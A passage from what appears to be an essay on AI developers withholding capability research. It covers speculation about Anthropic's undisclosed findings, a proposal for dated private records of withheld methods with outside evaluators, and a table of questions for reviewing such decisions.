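Anthropic's word "generally" allows unspecified exceptions. The company has not published a list of the findings it has withheld, even one that leaves out the methods, so nobody outside the company can count them, check whether others have since rediscovered them, or compare the company's reasons with what it did.

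Outsiders guess at what developers withhold and why. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the full version of METR's report contains Anthropic's own perplexity scores, though he says he has no private information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have decided not to release one of its 2026 models because it was too specialised, too dangerous, or likely to speed up other developers. Each reason would call for a different response from a regulator.

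Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies set up a review board drawn from their safety and security teams, fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before each release, and store findings in a private repository that records the date. A useful entry would also give the estimated gain, the people who decided, whether the company uses the method, and when the company expects someone else to find it. Once another group publishes the method, the company could publish the entry with little downside.

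A few dozen such entries would provide evidence about how long methods stay secret, which every estimate of the speed-up currently lacks. If the average were three months, a method would have less than a 2 percent chance of staying undiscovered for a year, and withholding the researcher's method would delay a capability due next year by at most about half a day. If the average were three years, the chance would be 72 percent, and secrecy would be worth much more than most people assume.

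A review board of employees would still report to the company that profits from keeping findings secret. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor its measures of AI's share of research, its oversight of AI agents and its use of compute. It could also let them monitor its record of withheld findings without giving away any method.

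### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use the following questions before a decision, or afterwards if somebody kept a record.

| What goes wrong | Which way it errs | Questions that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy presented as restraint | Slows rivals but not the company | Would the company withhold this if it had no commercial value? Will it show the method to alignment researchers in confidence? |
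| Withholding papers while releasing or using stronger models | Speeds AI up | Which of the company's actions this year sped up AI most, and who reviewed it? Does the company use the method itself? |
| Safety researchers withdrawing | Slows alignment more than capabilities | What safety work will not happen as a result, and who else would do it? |
| Treating a small finding as decisive | Hurts science and alignment while barely slowing AI | What has to happen between this idea and a frontier training run, how likely is each step, and how long would it take? |
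| No record that outsiders can check | Hides mistakes in either direction | Who decided, when, and on what estimate? What would make them publish? How soon did somebody else find the last method they withheld? |

The university researcher with the compute-saving method has no product or profit margin to protect, so the first two rows hardly apply to her. She is more likely to treat four days as four months, or to set the paper aside and never reconsider it. Leaving a colleague a dated note of her estimate and what would change her mind would guard against both mistakes.
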